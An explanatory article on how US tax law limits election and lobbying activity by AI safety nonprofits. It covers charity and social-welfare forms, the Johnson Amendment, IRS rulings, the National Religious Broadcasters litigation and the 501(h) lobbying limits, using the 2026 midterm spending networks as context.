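# US tax-law limits on election activity by AI safety nonprofits

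## Which legal forms can a political nonprofit take, and which do AI safety groups use?

AI safety nonprofits work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through research, public education, or lobbying for new rules. In the United States, how much political activity such a group may do depends mainly on its federal tax status. A group that receives tax-deductible gifts may not support or oppose candidates, and may lobby only within limits. A group that forgoes deductible gifts may lobby without limit and do some election work. A political committee may spend everything it raises on elections, but it must publicly report its donors by name. Federal election law adds further rules about reporting and about who may give.

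Tax-law limits on election activity became pressing for the field in the 2026 midterm elections, when the nonprofit Public First Action and its affiliated political committees backed candidates who favored AI safeguards. AI investors and executives funded an opposing network, Leading the Future, to elect candidates friendly to the industry. Both sides combined several legal forms because each form permits some kinds of political work and prohibits others.

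### The forms and the groups that use them

Section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts about thirty kinds of organization from federal income tax. AI safety groups mostly use two of them, the 501(c)(3) and the 501(c)(4), named after the paragraphs that describe them.

A 501(c)(3) charity works for charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes, and its donors may deduct their gifts. In exchange, it may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities or intervene in any campaign for public office. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report for members of Congress, summarizes both restrictions. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, is a 501(c)(3), and its donation page, *Help us mitigate AI risks*, states that US donors may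 deduct their gifts. The Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, is also a 501(c)(3).

A charity is either a public charity or a private foundation. A public charity gets its money from many sources or qualifies in some other way, for instance as a university or a hospital. A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company. The law presumes that a 501(c)(3) is a private foundation until it shows otherwise, and foundations face stricter rules, including a tax on lobbying that effectively rules it out. Foundations matter to AI safety mainly as funders. For example, the youth-founded policy group Encode lists the Heising-Simons Foundation, a family foundation in California, as a supporter on its *Donate* page.

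A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, is also exempt from income tax, but its donors get no charitable deduction. It may lobby without limit, and it may work for or against candidates so long as that is not its primary activity. Several of the best-known AI policy groups have chosen this form, often alongside a charity with a similar name. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes itself as a 501(c)(4) that advances public policies on AI and national security. Former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. Lucidodata's digest of its filings, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*, lists it as a 501(c)(4). Its partner, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is a 501(c)(3). According to the center's page *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, ARI argues for specific legislative proposals,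 while the center does research and nonpartisan education.

Encode's status is slightly less well documented. Congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying filings, lists Encode AI Corporation as a 501(c)(4). A donor guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, also identifies it as one and covers the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project.

Political committees fall under a different part of the tax code, Section 527, which covers organizations that exist mainly to influence who wins or holds public office. A traditional political action committee, or PAC, may give money directly to candidates, but election law limits both how much it can give and how much it can accept from each donor. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, but it cannot donate to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Public First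 Action has three affiliated super PACs, and other committees became active in the elections during 2026. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Trackers of campaign money classify both as "pro-safety," but Gage puts them in a separate populist camp, arguing that they object more to who controls AI than to the technology.

| Form | Deductible gifts | Candidate work | Lobbying | Donor disclosure | AI safety examples |
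|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes | None | Limited | Large donors named to the IRS, generally not to the public | Center for AI Safety; Center for Responsible Innovation |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Yes, on somewhat less generous terms | None | In effect none | Large donors named publicly | Heising-Simons Foundation (as a funder) |
| Social welfare organization, 501(c)(4) | No | Some, if not the primary activity | Unlimited | Generally no public names | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; ARI; Encode; Public First Action |
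| Traditional PAC, section 527 | No | Yes, including capped gifts to candidates | Largely outside its tax-exempt function | Donors above a small threshold named publicly | — |
| Super PAC, section 527 | No | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | Largely outside its tax-exempt function | Donors above a small threshold named publicly | Public First PAC; Jobs and Democracy PAC; Defending Our Values |

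The Future of Life Institute belongs in one of the first two rows. Which one doesn't matter for elections, because groups in both rows are banned from supporting or opposing candidates.

### Why exemption comes with limits

A donor who itemizes deductions and pays a marginal rate of 32 percent saves up to $32 in federal income tax on a $100 gift to the Center for AI Safety, but nothing on the same gift to the Center's Action Fund. Because the deduction reduces federal revenue, other taxpayers in effect cover part of the gift to the charity. Defenders of the limits usually argue that these taxpayers should not have to pay for someone else's politics.

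The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). A group that wanted to lobby on tax policy argued that the limit on lobbying by charities violated its freedom of speech. The Court treated tax exemption and deductibility as subsidies provided through the tax system, and held that Congress need not subsidize lobbying. The group could still lobby, but not with deductible gifts.

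The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment of Political* (2022) observes that restrictions on politics generally tighten as the tax benefits to an organization or its donors grow. Charities get the largest benefits and face the tightest restrictions. A 501(c)(4) is also tax-exempt, but its donors get no charitable deduction, and it has far more room for political activity. A section 527 organization pays no tax on contributions but does pay tax on its investment income, and a 501(c)(4) that spends on elections can owe a similar tax. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) or a political committee are still free of gift tax, which matters a good deal to someone giving millions.

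In 1919 the Treasury said that groups formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda" were not educational, so gifts to them were not deductible. Courts then disagreed about what this meant. In *Slee v. Commissioner* (1930), a federal appeals court denied a deduction for gifts to the American Birth Control League because the League's lobbying did not seem confined to causes that served its charitable purpose. Congress added the lobbying limit to the statute in 1934. The record is thin, but senators were plainly concerned about deductible gifts. One complained of donors who deducted gifts made for "selfish" reasons, but worried that the new limit would also catch unselfish groups. Others answered that nobody could reliably tell the two apart, so gifts to any organization that lobbied should lose the deduction.

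Senator Lyndon Johnson added the ban on candidate work on the Senate floor in 1954, and people still call it the Johnson Amendment. According to Chung, Johnson compared it to the lobbying limit, which he wrongly described as a ban on all lobbying, and the record contains no other discussion of it. The subsidy argument is therefore mostly a later justification. It explains why Congress might refuse to fund campaigning through deductions, but not why a charity may do a little lobbying and no campaigning, since a small amount of either would cost the Treasury the same. It also doesn't explain why private foundations face stricter rules, even though their donors get slightly worse tax terms than donors to public charities. Congress had another concern about foundations, which was that organizations with so few funders could be abused.

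### Two agencies, two questions

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) administers the tax code, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers federal campaign-finance law. Both sets of rules apply to the same organization. The IRS determines whether the group still qualifies for its tax exemption and whether it owes any tax, while the FEC determines what the group must report and whether its donors could lawfully give.

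Nonprofits must comply with election law and tax law separately. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations, including nonprofits, to spend unlimited amounts on election advertising that they do not coordinate with candidates. The decision did not change the tax code. If an incorporated charity bought such an advertisement to endorse a congressional candidate and reported the purchase, it would break no federal limit on election spending but could still lose its tax exemption. The ruling mattered much more for 501(c)(4) groups, because the tax code already allowed them some campaigning. The Joint Committee on Taxation cites the ruling and the relative anonymity of donors as likely reasons these groups became more involved in elections.

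The FEC and the IRS also use different tests for advertisements. The FEC's rules are fairly firm. An advertisement that explicitly urges a candidate's election or defeat, without coordination, is an independent expenditure. A broadcast advertisement that merely refers to a federal candidate can count as an "electioneering communication," but only within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The IRS weighs all the facts and circumstances, with no bright-line definition of campaign intervention and no fixed point at which a person becomes a candidate. In a 1998 memorandum, it found that broadcasts criticizing a candidate by name within months of a primary were campaign intervention despite their educational content, but that messages criticizing Congress without naming any candidate were not.

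Suppose a 501(c)(4) runs a television advertisement in August of an election year, telling viewers that their congresswoman voted to block state AI laws and asking them to call her office. Her primary is over, the general election is more than 60 days away, and the advertisement doesn't mention voting. The FEC probably wouldn't consider it an election advertisement, so the group would have nothing to report to the FEC. The IRS could see it differently. If a bill on the subject is pending, the advertisement looks like lobbying, which a 501(c)(4) may do without limit. If no bill is pending and the group runs the advertisement only in districts with close races, the IRS may count it as campaign intervention, which counts toward the group's limit on election work. If the same advertisement ran in October, the FEC's answer would change because the election would be less than 60 days away. The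 tax treatment might stay the same, although closeness to an election is one of the facts the IRS considers.

The FEC deals only with federal candidates, and state agencies handle the rest. The federal tax ban on campaigning by charities covers all of them, because tax law counts anyone who seeks elective office at the national, state or local level as a candidate. A charity that endorses a state legislator for sponsoring an AI bill therefore breaks the ban, even though the FEC has no authority over the race.

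### The two networks of 2026

Leading the Future appeared in August 2025. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) identifies its leaders as Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican digital firm, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leading the Future's launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), announced "federal and state Super PACs and 501(c)(4) issue advocacy organizations" and gave its mission as keeping the United States the global leader in AI. In practice that has meant supporting one light federal framework in place of separate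 state laws. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, followed in the autumn to run issue advertisements.

Public First Action grew out of an effort that Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman from Utah, launched in late November 2025 to counter the industry's spending. It is a 501(c)(4), and Citation Needed's *Public First* describes it as the parent of three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats. Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. The third, Public First PAC, works with both parties. The AI company Anthropic, a major donor, announced its first gift in Anthropic (2026), which lists the group's aims as transparency from the developers of the most powerful models, a strong federal framework,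 export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress replaces them with stronger safeguards. Carson is also the president of ARI, a 501(c)(4) that works mainly on legislation, while his super PAC works only on elections.

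## What may a charity say and do about candidates?

A 501(c)(3) charity could not legally have joined either network's election work in 2026. Under the Johnson Amendment, a charity may not "participate in, or intervene in" any campaign for or against a candidate, including by publishing or distributing statements. Unlike the lobbying limit, the ban has no threshold, so even one endorsement that costs nothing violates it.

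Charities may still register voters, host debates, publish voter guides and take positions on issues that divide the candidates, provided they favor no candidate. Treasury regulations extend the ban to indirect support. They also treat anyone whom others propose for elective office as a candidate, so a legislator could become one before announcing a run, for instance if supporters start a public effort to draft her.

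### How the IRS judges a statement

The main guidance is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007). A revenue ruling is a published statement of how the agency applies tax law to a given set of facts. This one covers 21 hypothetical situations, and the IRS finds campaign intervention in nine of them. The IRS gives no formula for identifying intervention, and it warns that combining several activities might lead to a different result than doing each alone.

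The IRS lists seven key factors for judging whether a statement about an issue counts as campaign intervention. Four concern content: whether the statement identifies a candidate, whether it approves or disapproves of the candidate's positions or actions, whether it mentions voting or an election, and whether the issue has come up in the race as a difference between the candidates. The other three concern timing. A statement is more likely to count as intervention if it is made close to an election, and less likely if it belongs to a continuing series on the same subject or if its date depends on something other than the election, such as a scheduled vote on a bill. A charity can identify a candidate without using a name, for example with a photograph or a phrase like "the assemblyman who wrote our state's AI law."

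Two of the situations show how the factors combine. In Situation 14, a university buys newspaper advertisements shortly before a primary in which a senator is running. It asks readers to tell the senator to vote for a pending education bill and notes that he has opposed similar measures. The IRS finds no violation, because the Senate is about to vote on the bill, education has not been an issue in the race, and the advertisements don't mention the election. In Situation 15, an education group runs radio advertisements before a governor's re-election, ending with "Tell Governor E what you think about our under-funded schools." These are milder than the university's, since they don't give the governor's position. The IRS still finds a violation, because no legislative vote is coming up, the group has run no similar series before, and the governor's opponent has been attacking him over school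 funding.

AI charities don't control whether AI becomes a campaign issue, which makes that factor awkward for them. A charity might have criticized a congressman's position on AI for years without anyone connecting the criticism to an election. If super PACs then spend millions making AI regulation an issue in his race, the same criticism becomes riskier. A record of earlier statements on the subject and a pending vote both help reduce the risk.

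### Scorecards and questionnaires

The AI cases from here through the table below are hypothetical. Suppose a charity grades every member of Congress on ten votes about AI and publishes the grades in October of an election year. Two older rulings, both of which the IRS cites in its 2007 ruling, bear on this. Revenue Ruling 78-248 considered a conservation group's guide to incumbents' votes on land conservation. The group distributed the guide widely among voters during a campaign. Although the guide was factual and endorsed nobody, the IRS treated it as campaign intervention because its emphasis on one area of concern suggested that its purpose was not nonpartisan voter education.

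In Revenue Ruling 80-282, the IRS accepted a group's newsletter that reported how all members of Congress had voted on selected issues and marked whether each vote matched the group's own position. But the group sent the newsletter to its usual readers soon after the congressional session ended, and it did not point out who was running for re-election, comment on anyone's fitness for office, or target particular races.

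The October scorecard resembles the conservation guide, and a charity that promoted it to voters in close districts would almost certainly break the ban. The same grades are fairly safe if the charity emails them to its regular subscribers when the session ends, covers every member and doesn't mention elections. A scorecard that stays on the charity's website all year falls between these two, and becomes riskier if the charity starts advertising it in September.

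Suppose the charity sends a questionnaire to every candidate for a Senate seat and prints all the answers unedited. In the 1978 ruling, the IRS approved this when the questions covered a wide variety of issues and disapproved when the questions showed a bias. A questionnaire only about AI is therefore risky, even if the charity words it neutrally and treats all the candidates alike. Adding questions on health care, energy and defense would make it much safer, although a charity that knows only about AI may not want to.

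Asking candidates to endorse the charity's own proposals is riskier. The IRS treats it as a warning sign when the organizer of a candidate forum asks candidates to agree or disagree with its positions, and the same reasoning applies to a written pledge to support, say, licensing for the most powerful models. The charity could not grade the replies. It can still go ahead if a candidate doesn't reply. In Situation 8, a historical society invites four candidates, one declines, and the society announces that the candidate declined.

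### Endorsements by staff

It is safe for an AI safety charity if one of its researchers posts on her personal account that people should vote for the state senator who wrote an AI safety bill. In Situation 3, a hospital's chief executive lets a candidate list him, with his title, in an advertisement that the campaign pays for. In Situation 5, a minister endorses a candidate at the candidate's headquarters, and the local newspaper identifies the minister's church. The IRS attributes neither endorsement to the organization, because neither man used its publications, events or money. The advertisement said that titles were for identification only, but the minister gave no disclaimer, so a disclaimer is sensible but isn't decisive.

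If the researcher repeats her endorsement in the charity's newsletter, the charity has broken the ban. In Situation 4, which is nearly identical, a university president writes in his regular newsletter column that it is his "personal opinion" that a candidate should be re-elected, and pays for the column's share of the printing costs himself. The IRS still treats the endorsement as the university's because the newsletter is an official publication. An endorsement at an official meeting also breaks the ban, as in Situation 6, where a conservation group's chairman makes one.

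Social media can blur this line. The IRS wrote the ruling in 2007, when few people announced their employer's work from personal accounts. If the charity's communications staff write some of the researcher's posts, or if the charity sends readers to her account for its news, the account begins to look like an official publication, and endorsing a candidate there would be risky. The charity would be barred from reposting her endorsement on its own account.

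### Posts on a charity's forum

Some charities run web forums where anyone may post, such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which both carry much discussion of AI safety. If a user posts an appeal for donations to a congressional candidate who wrote an AI bill, it is unsettled whether the charity has intervened in the campaign. The part of the IRS's 2007 ruling on websites covers only what a charity posts itself and which pages it links to.

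The charity's best precedent is Revenue Ruling 72-513, in which the IRS held that a university did not intervene in a campaign by providing an office and money for a student newspaper that published students' political opinions. The students chose what to print, and the university did not adopt their views. A forum is in a similar position if it lets users post on any subject and applies the same rules to supporters and opponents of every candidate. The IRS also considers equal access when a charity rents out a hall or a mailing list.

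The analogy weakens as the charity's staff become more involved. The IRS reasons that a charity controls whether it links to a page and is therefore responsible for the consequences, even when someone else writes the page. The same reasoning could apply to choosing which posts to feature. A post that sits among hundreds of others probably poses a low risk. The risk is much higher if staff put it on the front page, send it out in a weekly email or give it a prize, because the charity has then singled out one candidate's appeal. If an employee writes the appeal in an official capacity, or the charity pins it as an announcement, the case is close to Situation 21, in which a church breaks the rules by posting "Lend your support to B" on its own site.

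A forum could lower its risk by labeling every post about a candidate as the writer's own view and keeping such posts out of anything staff select. Banning them would be safer still, but users would lose a place to discuss elections, and nothing in the published rulings clearly requires a ban. A post that recommends donating to a 501(c)(4) for its lobbying is less risky, since it need not favor any candidate. Asking for donations to a super PAC is closer to asking for support for the candidates it backs.

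Several other situations in the ruling have obvious counterparts in AI safety work:

| Hypothetical | Likely result | Nearest situation |
|---|---|---|
| Before an election, a charity phones voters about AI and offers rides to the polls only to those who agree with one candidate | Barred | 2: an environmental group does the same |
| At its annual dinner, a charity's director names nobody but asks guests to vote for AI safeguards in a state senate race where the candidates disagree about them | Barred | 16: a speech about mass transit |
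| A charity welcomes a congressman to its conference by his title, and nobody mentions that he is running again | Safe | 10 and 11: a lieutenant governor at a meeting, a congressman at a hospital |
| A director thanks a mayor for funding AI research and asks the audience to support him in November | Barred | 13: an orchestra thanks a mayor for free concerts |
| A charity rents its email list to a candidate who favors AI safeguards, at a fair price, and refuses her opponent | Barred | 18: a theater rents its list to one campaign |
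| A charity links to a newspaper article about its research, and the newspaper endorses candidates elsewhere on its site | Safe | 20: a hospital links to a favorable article |

### What a violation costs

If a charity campaigns for or against a candidate, the IRS can revoke its tax exemption, impose an excise tax on the campaign spending, or both. After revocation, the organization may owe income tax, and donors can no longer deduct new gifts. Under Section 504 of the tax code, a charity that loses its status for campaigning cannot later qualify as a 501(c)(4), with an exception for churches. It would need a separate organization for 501(c)(4) work.

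Section 4955 imposes the excise tax in two stages. The charity first owes 10 percent of the amount it spent on the campaign. A manager who agreed to the spending knowing it was political owes 2.5 percent, up to $5,000 for each expenditure, unless the manager had reasonable cause and did not act willfully. If the charity fails to correct the violation in time, it owes a further 100 percent, and a manager who refused to agree to the correction owes 50 percent, up to $10,000. To correct a violation, the charity must recover as much of the money as it can and set up safeguards against a repeat.

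A charity that spends $40,000 on an advertisement for a candidate owes $4,000 in tax, and a director who knowingly approved the spending owes $1,000. If the charity doesn't correct the violation, it owes another $40,000, and a director who blocks the correction owes $10,000. A one-line endorsement in an email newsletter costs almost nothing to send, so the tax on it would be trivial, and revocation is the only substantial penalty for speech of that kind.

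In flagrant cases, the IRS can also assess taxes immediately instead of waiting for the end of the tax year, and it can ask a court to stop the spending. National Religious Broadcasters' *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) cites these powers as part of the reason the association and its fellow plaintiffs stay silent about candidates.

### The church that lost its exemption

The leading court case on revocation arose from advertisements placed four days before the 1992 presidential election. The Church at Pierce Creek, run by Branch Ministries in upstate New York, took out full-page advertisements in *USA Today* and the *Washington Times* urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton. The advertisements named the church as a sponsor and invited tax-deductible donations to help pay for them. The IRS revoked the church's tax exemption in 1995.

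In *Branch Ministries v. Rossotti* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the revocation of the church's tax exemption. The church argued that the IRS had burdened its free exercise of religion. The court answered that losing the exemption left the church with less money but did not force it to give up any belief. The church could also express its views through a related 501(c)(4), which could create a political committee, provided that no tax-deductible gifts paid for the campaigning. The church also claimed that the IRS had singled it out, since other churches had welcomed candidates to their pulpits. The court found those cases too different from this one, in which the church had put its name on a national advertisement and used it to ask for tax-deductible gifts.

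The court relied on the reasoning of *Regan v. Taxation With Representation*, which held in 1983 that Congress need not subsidize lobbying. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement of Prohibition on Political Campaign* (2026) points out, however, that the church based its case on religious exercise, not on the Free Speech Clause. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a First Amendment challenge to the campaign ban.

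### *National Religious Broadcasters v. Bessent*

For a while, it seemed that a newer case might change the rule. In August 2024, two Texas churches, an association of Christian broadcasters and the prayer ministry Intercessors for America sued the IRS in federal court in Texas, asking the court to declare the ban unconstitutional. The government defended the ban at first. In a December 2024 brief quoted in Leddy's *Court Strikes Down Proposed Settlement in Johnson Amendment Case*, the IRS said that the plaintiffs "remain free to intervene in political campaigns" if they give up the tax benefits.

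Under the Trump administration, the IRS changed its position. On July 7, 2025, National Religious Broadcasters and the IRS filed a *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Judgment* (2025), asking the judge to approve their settlement and make it a court order. They argued that, in the ordinary sense of the words, a house of worship does not "participate" or "intervene" in a campaign when it speaks to its own congregation about politics during services and from a religious point of view. They compared such speech to a family discussing candidates. They added that a broader reading would favor religions that avoid politics over religions that don't. The order would have stopped the IRS from enforcing the ban against the two churches for such speech, and the plaintiffs would have dropped their other claims.

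More than 1,800 nonprofits signed a letter against the settlement. Americans United for Separation of Church and State, an advocacy group that is itself a charity, tried to join the case as a defendant. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Religious Broadcasters v. Werfel* quotes the group's objection that secular charities "will remain unable to endorse or oppose political candidates through their own channels." Judge J. Campbell Barker refused to make the group a party but let it file a brief.

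On March 31, 2026, Judge Barker dismissed the case without deciding whether the ban is constitutional, holding that two statutes took away his power to hear it. The Anti-Injunction Act bars suits to stop the government from assessing or collecting a tax. The Declaratory Judgment Act lets courts declare people's legal rights, but makes an exception for federal taxes.

Barker rejected the plaintiffs' argument that their case was about speech, calling it a "false dichotomy," according to the Congressional Research Service. The ban is a condition for receiving tax benefits, so an order against enforcing it would affect how much tax the government could collect. He followed *Bob Jones University v. Simon* (1974), in which the Supreme Court treated a suit to keep a school's exemption as a suit to prevent taxation. The government's support for the settlement made no difference, because parties cannot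 give a court jurisdiction by agreeing to it. He also did not accept that the plaintiffs had no other remedy. An organization can pay a tax and sue for a refund or, if the IRS rules against its exempt status, challenge that ruling under Section 7428 of the tax code.

A charity can take either route only after the IRS has acted. It therefore can't get a court to rule in advance on whether it may publish a particular scorecard, except perhaps by persuading another judge to read the statutes differently. A charity that challenges a revocation under Section 7428 may end up in federal court in Washington, where *Branch Ministries* is binding precedent.

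Three days after the dismissal, the administration promised in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* (2026) to explain how the ban applies to religious groups. The announcement repeated the settlement's main idea, that a house of worship's communications with its congregation in connection with services are not campaign intervention. The Catholic Herald's *Trump administration to issue guidance for religious nonprofits on Johnson Amendment* (2026) reported that the guidance would come out later that year.

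The plaintiffs meanwhile appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The National Religious Broadcasters brief argues that the Anti-Injunction Act is only a procedural rule, which the government can waive and did. It also argues that the act doesn't apply, because the ban restricts speech, any tax would follow only after several steps, and the plaintiffs would have to break the law before they could use the other remedies.

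The Justice Department filed its own brief on September 21, 2026, asking the court to reverse the dismissal, though for different reasons. *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026), published by the lead plaintiff, reports that the department argues the case falls within an exception to the Anti-Injunction Act. The department also invokes the church autonomy doctrine, which keeps civil courts out of churches' internal religious affairs. Because the government and the plaintiffs are on the same side, outside groups such as Americans United and the Freedom From Religion Foundation are making the opposing arguments. The court had not ruled when *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court* (Brumley, 2026) reported on the case on October 1, and neither a ruling nor the promised guidance appears to have come out by early December.

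### Why a church exception would not help an AI charity

The settlement would have protected only a house of worship speaking to its congregation about politics as its faith sees it, through its customary channels and in connection with religious services. An AI safety charity meets none of these conditions. The National Religious Broadcasters brief concedes that the order would not have covered even the lead plaintiff's comparisons of candidates, Intercessors for America's voter guides, or anything the two churches said outside worship. The government also maintained throughout that charities that intervene in campaigns may not keep their exemption.

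A win for the plaintiffs on appeal would not change this by itself. The Fifth Circuit is deciding whether the trial court may hear the case, and even if it may, the parties still want the same narrow order. The church autonomy argument would not help a secular AI charity either, because it asks courts to stay out of ecclesiastical affairs, which such a charity does not have.

The forthcoming guidance could in principle cover secular charities too. Loeb & Loeb's *IRS and Treasury Release 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* (2025) shows that the IRS put the campaign ban on its agenda without limiting the project to churches. But the later Treasury announcement is about religious organizations, so a secular charity has no reason to plan on being covered.

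A secular group might instead argue that an exception for churches is unconstitutional because it favors religion. In *Texas Monthly v. Bullock* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a state sales-tax exemption that applied only to religious publications. But a court that agreed with the group might simply cancel the exception, leaving both churches and secular charities under the old ban.

### The free-speech case against the ban

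Opponents of the ban have an argument that applies as much to secular charities as to churches. National Religious Broadcasters' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief* begins by observing that the tax code silences only one class of nonprofit about candidates. The association's appeal brief gives an example from its campaign to keep AM radio in cars. Carmakers may praise or attack members of Congress over the issue, while the association says nothing for fear of violating the ban. AI charities could make the same complaint. A charity that has studied a safety bill can't tell voters that the legislator who wrote it deserves to win, even though an AI company's investors can pay for advertisements against that legislator.

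The opponents also object that the test is vague. An organization that can't tell in advance which statements the IRS will count may avoid lawful ones too. *Judge Stops IRS Deal That Would Allow Nonprofit Political Speech*, by the National Taxpayers Union, a secular group that campaigns for lower taxes, adds that the Anti-Injunction Act makes it impossible to challenge speech rules that Congress has placed in the tax code. That is too strong, since a charity can sue after the IRS acts, but few boards would risk their exemption to get a ruling.

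The usual reply, from *Regan*, is that the ban leaves charities free to speak and only denies them a subsidy for it. A group that wants to campaign can give up deductible gifts or set up a 501(c)(4) to do it. Three justices in *Regan* wrote separately that the 501(c)(4) option was essential, because without it the limit on lobbying would punish charities for speaking with unsubsidized money. The reply is fairly convincing for AI safety groups that already have such an affiliate, like the Center for AI Safety. It is less convincing for a small charity that would have to pay for a second organization, with its own board and accounts, to publish one sentence about a candidate.

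The subsidy argument is also much stronger for spending than for speech that costs nothing. If charities could buy campaign advertisements, donors who now give to super PACs could give to charities instead, deduct the gifts and keep their names out of public reports. Opponents of the Texas settlement had a similar fear. Leddy reports that Guthrie Graves-Fitzsimmons of the Interfaith Alliance warned that political operatives would send money through churches. Donors are putting millions into each side of the fight over AI policy, so AI charities would be an obvious channel too. These concerns hardly apply to a director who names a preferred candidate in a newsletter that the charity would have sent anyway.

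The Free Speech Fairness Act, which members of Congress have introduced repeatedly since the mid-2010s, roughly follows that distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let any 501(c)(3) make statements about candidates in the ordinary course of its regular activities if the expense is minimal. That would probably permit the researcher's newsletter endorsement, but a $40,000 advertisement would still break the ban. The House version of the 2017 tax law contained a similar provision, which Congress removed before passing the law.

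## How much can a charity lobby, and how are ballot measures counted?

A charity has much more freedom with bills than with candidates. It may tell legislators how to vote on an AI safety bill and ask the public to do the same, as long as lobbying does not become a substantial part of its activities. Congress never defined "substantial." A public charity can either leave that judgment to the IRS and the courts or make the 501(h) election and accept fixed dollar limits.

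### The "substantial part" test

The default test applies to every charity that has not made the election. The IRS weighs all the facts and circumstances, including the charity's spending on lobbying and the time its staff and volunteers give to it. According to Chung, courts have also considered how important lobbying is to the group's purpose and whether the group lobbies continuously.

Court decisions give only rough guidance on how much lobbying a charity can do. In *Seasongood v. Commissioner* (1955), a federal appeals court held that lobbying was not substantial when it made up less than 5 percent of a group's activities. In *Haswell v. United States* (1974), according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, the court found lobbying substantial when it took roughly 16 to 20 percent of a group's spending and was an important part of its mission. Chung cites *Haswell* for the opposite result,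 apparently by mistake. Another appeals court, in *Christian Echoes National Ministry v. United States* (1972), refused to use a percentage. A charity that keeps its lobbying under 5 percent is probably safe, but no rule guarantees it.

The definition of lobbying is also uncertain under this test. The *Christian Echoes* court counted articles that urged readers to react to general policy positions, even though they mentioned no specific legislation. An AI charity that regularly publishes calls for strict regulation can't be sure that the IRS won't count them as lobbying, even if they name no bill.

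The charity can lose its exemption for a single year of excessive lobbying. If it does, it also owes a tax of 5 percent of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who approved the spending knowing it would likely lead to the loss of exemption can owe another 5 percent. The IRS has no milder penalty, because this tax applies only when the charity loses its exemption.

### The 501(h) election

Congress created the election in 1976. Churches and private foundations can't use it, but most other charities can. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity makes the election by filing Form 5768 at any time during the first tax year it will cover, so it could file in December, after a busy legislative session. The election stays in effect until the charity revokes it.

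The limit depends on the charity's exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly everything it spends on its mission. That includes salaries, overhead and the lobbying itself, but not fundraising or certain capital costs. Each year the charity may spend on lobbying:

- 20 percent of the first $500,000 of exempt-purpose spending;
- 15 percent of the next $500,000;
- 10 percent of the next $500,000;
- 5 percent of the rest, up to a total lobbying limit of $1 million.

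No more than a quarter of a charity's lobbying limit may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to act on legislation. A charity with $4 million of exempt-purpose spending is allowed $100,000 for the first $500,000, $75,000 for the second, $50,000 for the third, and $125,000 for the remaining $2.5 million. Its limit is therefore $350,000. It may spend all of that on direct lobbying, but no more than $87,500 on grassroots lobbying.

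| Exempt-purpose spending | Lobbying limit | Limit as a share of spending | Grassroots limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
| $4 million | $350,000 | 8.75% | $87,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $46 million | $1 million | 2.2% | $250,000 |

For a small charity, the 501(h) election is nearly always the better choice. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* notes that an electing charity doesn't have to count volunteer work that costs it nothing, and that its managers face no personal penalty if it exceeds the limits. Even so, fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had made the election, according to a 2012 estimate that Chung cites. Many of the others presumably don't lobby.

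The choice is harder for a large charity, because the $1 million cap takes effect once exempt-purpose spending reaches $17 million. Congress set the cap in 1976 and has not adjusted it for inflation. The Future of Life Institute's total expenses were $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and $46.2 million in 2025, according to the institute's *Finances*. If nearly all of this was exempt-purpose spending, its limit under the election would have been about $1 million in both years. Without the cap, the formula would have allowed it almost $2.5 million in 2025.

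The Future of Life Institute can make the Section 501(h) election only if it is a public charity. Its *Financial Statements* place it under Section 509(a)(3), which treats charities that support other public charities as public charities too. The statements give this classification even though they show that 99 percent of the institute's 2025 income came from one donor, which would normally suggest a private foundation.

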